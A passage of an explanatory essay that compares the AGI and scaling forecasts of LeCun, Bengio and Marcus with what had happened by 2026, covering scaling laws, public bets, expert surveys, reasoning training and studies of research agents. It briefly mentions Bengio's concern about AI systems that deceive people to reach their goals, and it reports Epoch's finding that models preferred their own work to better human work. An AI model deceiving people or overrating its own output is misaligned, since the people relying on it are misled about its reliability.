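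| AGI is a long way off | Yes, perhaps 50 or 100 years | Far off, but he refused to give a date | Most likely 2050, with a very wide range |

To conclude that scaling will fail because networks lack some ability, one must also assume that a larger network of the same kind can't develop it. Marcus argued directly for that assumption. LeCun expected such abilities to develop through training, but he thought researchers were training their machines on the wrong task, so more of the same training would not help.

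Predicting that AGI is far off also requires assuming that researchers will take a long time to find what is missing. LeCun tried to support this assumption in an interview with the futurist Martin Ford, held some time between February and August 2018 and published in *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018). He said researchers might find a way for machines to learn about the world from videos in two years and need another ten to make it work properly, or the whole process might take ten or twenty years. He called this the first mountain and said nobody knew how many stood behind it. He therefore concluded that AGI "might take 50 years, it might take 100 years".

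The estimate depends heavily on the number of mountains and on whether researchers must climb them one at a time. Five problems that take ten years each would take 50 years if researchers had to solve them in order, but could take closer to ten if different groups worked on them at the same time or if one solution took care of several. Bengio used the same image, which he credited to LeCun, and drew the safer conclusion that no one could put a date on AGI. Not knowing how many obstacles remain is a reason to give a wide range of dates, including early ones.

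### What they said between 2017 and early 2020

In April 2017, six months before the New York debate, LeCun said machines were decades away from matching human intelligence (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away From Matching the Human Brain*). That October, he told The Verge that machines were not even close to a rat in general intelligence. In November, at Brown, he compared robots unfavourably with cats and said that "major pieces of learning" were still missing.

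These comparisons fairly described what machines lacked, but they are less useful for judging how far AI was from general intelligence, because they suggest that machines will reach the level of a rat, then a cat, then a person. The roboticist Rodney Brooks reasoned similarly when he predicted that machines would be only as smart as a mouse by 2029. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) quotes him and gives his date for humanlike intelligence as 2200. But a Go program could already beat every human player without having any of a rat's abilities, and there was no reason to think that later systems would follow the order in which animals evolved.

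Bengio told Ford that researchers were "missing the basic ingredients", and his main example was the understanding of causes. He thought the main concepts of deep learning would last but would not reach AGI without additions. When asked for a date, he said "it's useless to guess a date because we have no clue", and said only that AGI was not coming in the next few years. At NeurIPS in December 2019 he again rejected the idea that a bigger network would be enough, but he was fairly hopeful about extending deep learning, and TechTalks quotes him as seeing "a path from where we are now" to deliberate reasoning.

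Marcus gave Ford the earliest dates of the three. He thought AGI might arrive in 2030 "if we're phenomenally lucky", more likely in 2050, and at worst in 2130. He was optimistic because of the money and people in the field. Progress so far impressed him less, and he complained that Apple's Siri did not work very differently from ELIZA, a 1960s program that matched sentences to templates. Marcus could be the sharpest critic of deep learning and still expect AGI sooner than one of its inventors did because he thought he knew which ingredients were missing and expected the field to adopt them eventually.

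Marcus was much firmer about scaling. In *The Next Decade in AI*, finished in February 2020, he describes how his children, aged five and seven, read the sentence "The cat is on the mat". He asked whether an elephant could go on the mat, and the older child said it depended on how big the mat was. Marcus thought the boy had built a small model of the scene and reasoned about it. He wrote that expecting such models to emerge from ever more text was "like waiting for a miracle", and that without structured internal models, AI systems would "forever resemble GPT-2".

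Ford also asked everyone for the year by which human-level AI would have at least a 50% chance of existing. Eighteen people answered, most of them anonymously, and five declined. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the earliest year, 2029, and Brooks gave the latest, 2200. The average was 2099, and only four people named a year before 2068. Brooks later wrote that he might have skewed the average a little. Without his answer it drops to about 2093, which is also the median of all eighteen.

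Ford's interviewees agreed more about the next step, which many of them said was unsupervised learning, according to Axios. Most successful AI of the following years did begin with unsupervised learning. But the interviewees had in mind something like a child who learns by wandering about and poking at things, while the successful systems learned mostly from text.

### The view that neither stage heard

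No one in either debate thought that scaling existing methods would get most of the way to AGI. Sutton's essay of March 2019 came close to this view, though he advised looking for general methods that can use more computation, including ones nobody had yet invented. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, went further. In November 2018, while Marcus and LeCun were quarrelling on Twitter, he told a conference in Silicon Valley that near-term AGI was a "serious possibility", and pointed to the growth in computing power behind the successes of the previous six years.

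The best evidence for this view appeared in January 2020, a month before Marcus wrote about a miracle. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained many networks of different sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

*N* is the number of weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary. The formula holds when the network has enough data and training time. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion weights, for which the formula gives a loss of 2.30. The loss is again −ln *p*, so the network typically gave the correct token a probability of 10%. For a network with 175 billion weights, the formula gives a loss of 1.60, or a probability of 20%. OpenAI released a network of that size, GPT-3, a few months later, and its loss roughly continued the trend. Kaplan and colleagues expected that "larger models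 will continue to perform better".

The formula predicts a network's loss, but not how low the loss must be before the network can keep count of frogs on a log. Marcus could accept the formula and still deny that lowering the loss further would produce reasoning. Supporters of scaling were guessing that a network would eventually exhaust the other ways to improve, such as learning grammar and common phrases, and could then predict the number of frogs better only by counting them.

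Marcus thought he already had evidence against this guess. While he was editing his paper, Google released Meena, a chatbot trained on almost ten times as much text as GPT-2. Meena was fluent, but in one conversation it named the same band as its favourite and its least favourite. Marcus concluded that "more data alone is probably not going to solve this". One tenfold increase was weak evidence for that conclusion, because the scaling laws predicted only a modest improvement from each such increase, and the people who turned out to be right were extrapolating over many of them.

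Most researchers did not expect AGI soon either. AI Impacts, which collects surveys of expert opinion, lists a 2019 survey of 296 researchers from two leading machine learning conferences. Their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2059. Marcus's best guess was a little earlier than that, and LeCun's was later. Brooks, however, mentions a conference at which 37% of respondents expected human-level AI within five to ten years, though he suspected that many of them had more confidence than expertise. In 2022 the median in the main survey was almost the same, at 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, it was 2047.

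### LeCun against language models

The success of language models gave LeCun the strongest claim to have been right, because they learned mainly by self-supervised prediction, as he had recommended. Their training also resembles his cake analogy, since they learn mostly by predicting text (the cake), then from human examples (the icing), and finally by reinforcement learning (the cherry). But he became the best-known critic of language models among the pioneers of deep learning, because he had wanted machines to learn from the physical world.

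Some of LeCun's objections were predictions, and the clearest one failed. In January 2022, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object moves too, but LeCun thought no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. About a year later, OpenAI's chatbots were answering such questions correctly. People may rarely state this fact, but they write a lot that makes sense only if it is true.

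In March 2023, at another debate at NYU, LeCun argued that small errors ruin long answers. If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing an error that makes the answer wrong, an answer of 10,000 tokens will almost never be correct. But this assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. If it corrects 99% of its errors, the chance per token is in effect one in 100,000, and it gets a 10,000-token answer right about 90% of the time. Reasoning models learned to check and correct their work. LeCun's argument explained well why the chatbots of 2023 made mistakes in long answers, but it was a poor guide to what later models could do.

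By 2024 he was arguing that language models would never reach human-level intelligence, a phrase he preferred to "AGI". OODA Loop's *Meta's AI chief* quotes him as saying that "there is no such thing as AGI", because human intelligence is itself specialised. That October he was still using cats as his standard. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* relays an interview in which he said cats have a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory, some reasoning and an ability to plan, all of which he thought the leading AI systems lacked. The same month he wrote online that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade. His earlier estimate had been 50 or 100 years, but he had not changed his mind about what was missing.

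Shortly before he left Meta, LeCun discussed language models on a panel with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind. Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?* summarises the exchange. LeCun said the progress of language models was levelling off, and that he had seen three generations of researchers wrongly expect human-level AI to arrive soon. He also calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the text that trains a large language model, and he considered the visual data far richer.

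The calculation is less persuasive than it looks, because much of what reaches the eyes is redundant. Marcus had pointed out in 2020 that blind children develop rich internal models and learn to talk about the world without any visual input. Brown replied on the panel that he saw no sign of a slowdown. He also thought that a system that needs a lot of data can still become very good, since chess programs play far more games than any person and then beat everyone. Results in mathematics and on the ARC tests in 2026 soon supported his view that progress was not slowing.

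LeCun's more specific prediction was that a language model would never be able to clear a dinner table and load a dishwasher. This is a better test of his view, because the task requires a machine to predict how its actions will affect objects it has not handled before. But if a robot that loads dishwashers combines a language model with networks trained on video and movement, the two sides will disagree about which part explains its success.

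In November 2025 LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that would develop world models based on his ideas. Earlier that year his group had trained V-JEPA 2 on a further 62 hours of robot video, after which it could plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. However, the same model did little better than guessing on a harder test of intuitive physics. His proposal is therefore still unproven, but it could succeed even though several of his predictions about language models were wrong.

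### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio changed his mind more about when human-level AI might arrive than about methods. In July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that it might be only years away, though he had once thought it was decades or even centuries away. That year he also supported a pause in developing the most powerful systems. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer kinds of AI. He also leads the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence on AI's abilities and risks.

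Bengio explained his new position to Canadian civil servants in an interview, the Canada School of Public Service's *Reflections by Yoshua Bengio* (2025). He expected computers to match or exceed people's mental abilities "in a few years, or perhaps in a decade or two". His main evidence was that the length of the tasks AI could complete had been doubling every seven months. If that continued, AI would progress from two-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, about 167 hours, in a little under four years.

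That is an extrapolation, and Bengio accepted that progress might stop within six months, though he thought it more likely to continue. He also said that existing systems were still far worse at reasoning and planning than an average person. His view in 2019 had been similar: he took the lack of System 2 abilities as a sign that a good deal of research remained. By 2025 he had seen machines acquire some of those abilities quickly, and he no longer thought the rest would necessarily take long.

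Bengio's shorter timeline was also part of his reason for turning to safety. Someone who expected AGI in 2099 could worry about safety and still reasonably leave most of the work to a later generation. Bengio said he changed the direction of his work after thinking about the lives his children and grandson would have in ten or twenty years. He worried about systems that deceive people to reach their goals, and he wanted AI that would do nothing, or admit that it did not know, when it could not be sure of acting properly.

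### Marcus's predictions and bets

Marcus continued to predict that deep learning would run into trouble, most famously in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a March 2022 essay. That June he argued about it with the blogger Scott Alexander, who had gone back to Marcus's list of questions that GPT-2 got wrong. In one, GPT-2 added one trophy to two and got five. *My Bet*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a repeating pattern in which critics find simple tasks that a model fails, a larger model succeeds at them, and the critics then find slightly harder ones.

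Marcus responded by offering to bet that if OpenAI gave him unrestricted access to GPT-4, which it had not yet released, he and Ernest Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he expected Marcus to win, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. Marcus would have won, since GPT-4 made plenty of such mistakes in 2023. But the bet tested whether GPT-4 would be free of errors, which almost nobody had claimed. Most of the particular errors on Marcus's lists did disappear, as Alexander had said they would.

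In December 2022, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Marcus and Vincent Boucher held a larger debate with more than a dozen speakers. *An epic AI Debate* (Marcus, 2022) reports that none of them thought current AI was anything like AGI. The computer scientist Jeff Clune thought AGI might arrive by 2030, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of deep learning, believed that the essential tools already existed. Marcus doubted that current approaches would ever solve four problems: reasoning, abstraction, compositionality (building new meanings from known parts) and factuality. Evidence since then has most weakened his case on reasoning and most supported it on factuality, since models still state falsehoods with confidence.

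Marcus's other bets have not yet reached their deadlines. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that there would be no AGI by the end of 2029. He proposed five tests and said that Musk would win if AI passed three. The tests were to follow the plot of a film, answer questions about a novel, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn ordinary written proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk did not take the bet. By the end of 2026 AI looked close to passing the proof test and furthest from passing the cooking test, which needs a capable robot.

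Marcus did agree a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, in December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The list repeats most of the tests offered to Musk and adds learning a new video game within hours. It also includes writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. AI can fail only two tasks, so it must manage at least one of these three. The Riemann proof is surely important enough to be considered, but the terms allow little or no human involvement, and Alpöge guided the early part of the work.

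### The predictions and their outcomes

| Who and when | What he said | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2017 | Machines need a new way of learning, by predicting what they observe | Right about prediction, which worked first and best on text |
| LeCun, 2018 | AGI might take 50 or 100 years | Undecided, but he had cut this to about ten years by 2024 |
| Bengio, 2018 | No AGI in the next few years | Right |
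| Bengio, 2019 | Bigger networks and more data will not be enough | Partly right: they achieved far more than he expected, and other kinds of training then added a good deal |
| Marcus, 2018 | AGI in 2030 at the earliest, more likely in 2050 | Undecided |
| Marcus, 2018 | Driverless taxis to any destination are at least a decade away | Too pessimistic for mapped cities: by 2024 anyone could order one within San Francisco |
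| Marcus, 2018 | He will eat his hat if a deep net can "invent math and astronomy" | Undecided: networks have solved famous problems, but have not founded a science |
| Marcus, 2020 | Expecting reasoning to emerge from more text is "like waiting for a miracle" | Mostly wrong |
| LeCun, 2022 | Text alone will never teach a model that an object moves with its table | Wrong |
| Marcus, 2022 | GPT-4 will make many mistakes in everyday reasoning | Right |
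| LeCun, 2025 | The progress of language models is levelling off | Wrong |
| LeCun, 2025 | A language model will never clear a table and load a dishwasher | Undecided |
| Bengio, 2025 | Rapid progress is more likely to continue than to stop | Right so far |

Marcus told Ford that a driverless service might soon work in a place like Phoenix, with good weather and orderly traffic. His estimate of a decade or more was mainly about places like Manhattan and Mumbai, and San Francisco is somewhere in between. He also warned that 99.99% accuracy would be much worse than a human driver. As in this case, he was often right about the importance of rare failures but wrong about how long it would take to reduce them.

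Marcus's pledge about the hat, which The Next Web reported, is harder to judge. Inventing mathematics could mean discovering important new mathematics, in which case Marcus was probably wrong. It could also mean coming up with the idea of proof without any human mathematics to learn from. No person has done that alone, so it would be an odd standard for a machine.

The table shows no clear winner. Claims that the systems of the time were unreliable or incomplete were usually right, but claims that a kind of system would never acquire some ability were right much less often. All three men underestimated what larger networks would be able to do. The predicted dates are hard to assess because most are still in the future as of 2026, although surveys and the forecasters' own later statements suggest that few of them would repeat a forecast of 2050.

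### Was reasoning training more scaling, or the missing ingredient?

Bengio and Marcus both held that AI needed something besides scaling. How well that judgement has aged depends partly on the training of reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024. They were wrong if that training was just another form of scaling and right if it was a new ingredient, though only one of them had described anything like it.

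There is a good argument for calling it scaling. The network is the same kind of transformer as before, and gradient descent still adjusts its weights. Designers added no variables, causal models or knowledge of objects. They let the model write at length and rewarded correct answers, so much of the improvement came from using more computation, both in training and in answering questions. A larger share of that computation went to practice, the kind of change Sutton had recommended.

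But the supporters of scaling in 2020 were talking about training larger networks to predict text, and reasoning training changed the task. A model that predicts text learns to write what people would probably write next, including their mistakes. Rewarding correct answers trains it to favor sound arguments over typical ones. Making GPT-3 larger would not have produced this change, because researchers had to think of training language models this way and make it work.

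DeepSeek's experiments suggest that both were necessary. The same reasoning training brought its large model to 71.0% on a mathematics contest, but a model with 32 billion weights to only 47.0%. The large model had 671 billion weights, though it used only a fraction of them for each token, and had learned from a great deal of text before the reasoning training began. The smaller model reached 72.6% when it was trained on the larger one's written solutions. A network of modest size could evidently hold the ability, but had trouble acquiring it through reasoning training of its own.

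The result fits Bengio's prediction best. He had said that more data and computation were important but insufficient, and that an extension of deep learning would produce deliberate reasoning. He was wrong about the form of the extension. He proposed modules that rarely interact and priors about causes, but the method that worked needed neither. It was closer to his suggestion that a trained intuition should propose steps for a slower process to follow.

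LeCun can also claim some support, since reinforcement learning worked well only on top of a large amount of self-supervised learning. Marcus has the weakest claim. His sentence about a miracle is defensible if read literally, because reasoning did not emerge from larger training corpora alone. But he used it to argue that researchers should stop working on large text predictors and build explicit models of the world instead, writing that every moment spent improving systems like GPT-2 might be better spent that way. Anyone who took this advice in 2020 would have abandoned work that reasoning models later depended on.

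### The distance that remained

Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, from November 2026, gives a better idea of what was still missing than any forecast. Epoch tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task, though two of the Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the staff standard, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

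The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. These failures look more like poor judgement about what is worth doing and whether it has gone well than an inability to bind a variable or to understand that unsupported things fall. Good judgement of this kind is difficult to train because no program can check the answer. None of the three men had made it the centre of his case, though Bengio's System 2 would presumably include it.

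OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measured how often the company's agents finished research tasks without help. In October, they completed an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

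Systems with these results were not yet AGI. A researcher who needed help with more than half of such short assignments would soon lose the job. But the share completed without help doubled in seven months, and in 2018 no AI system could have attempted the work. Neither study included physical work, so neither tested LeCun's dishwasher example. Both also measured performance on tasks that someone had already defined, while much of research is deciding which tasks to set.
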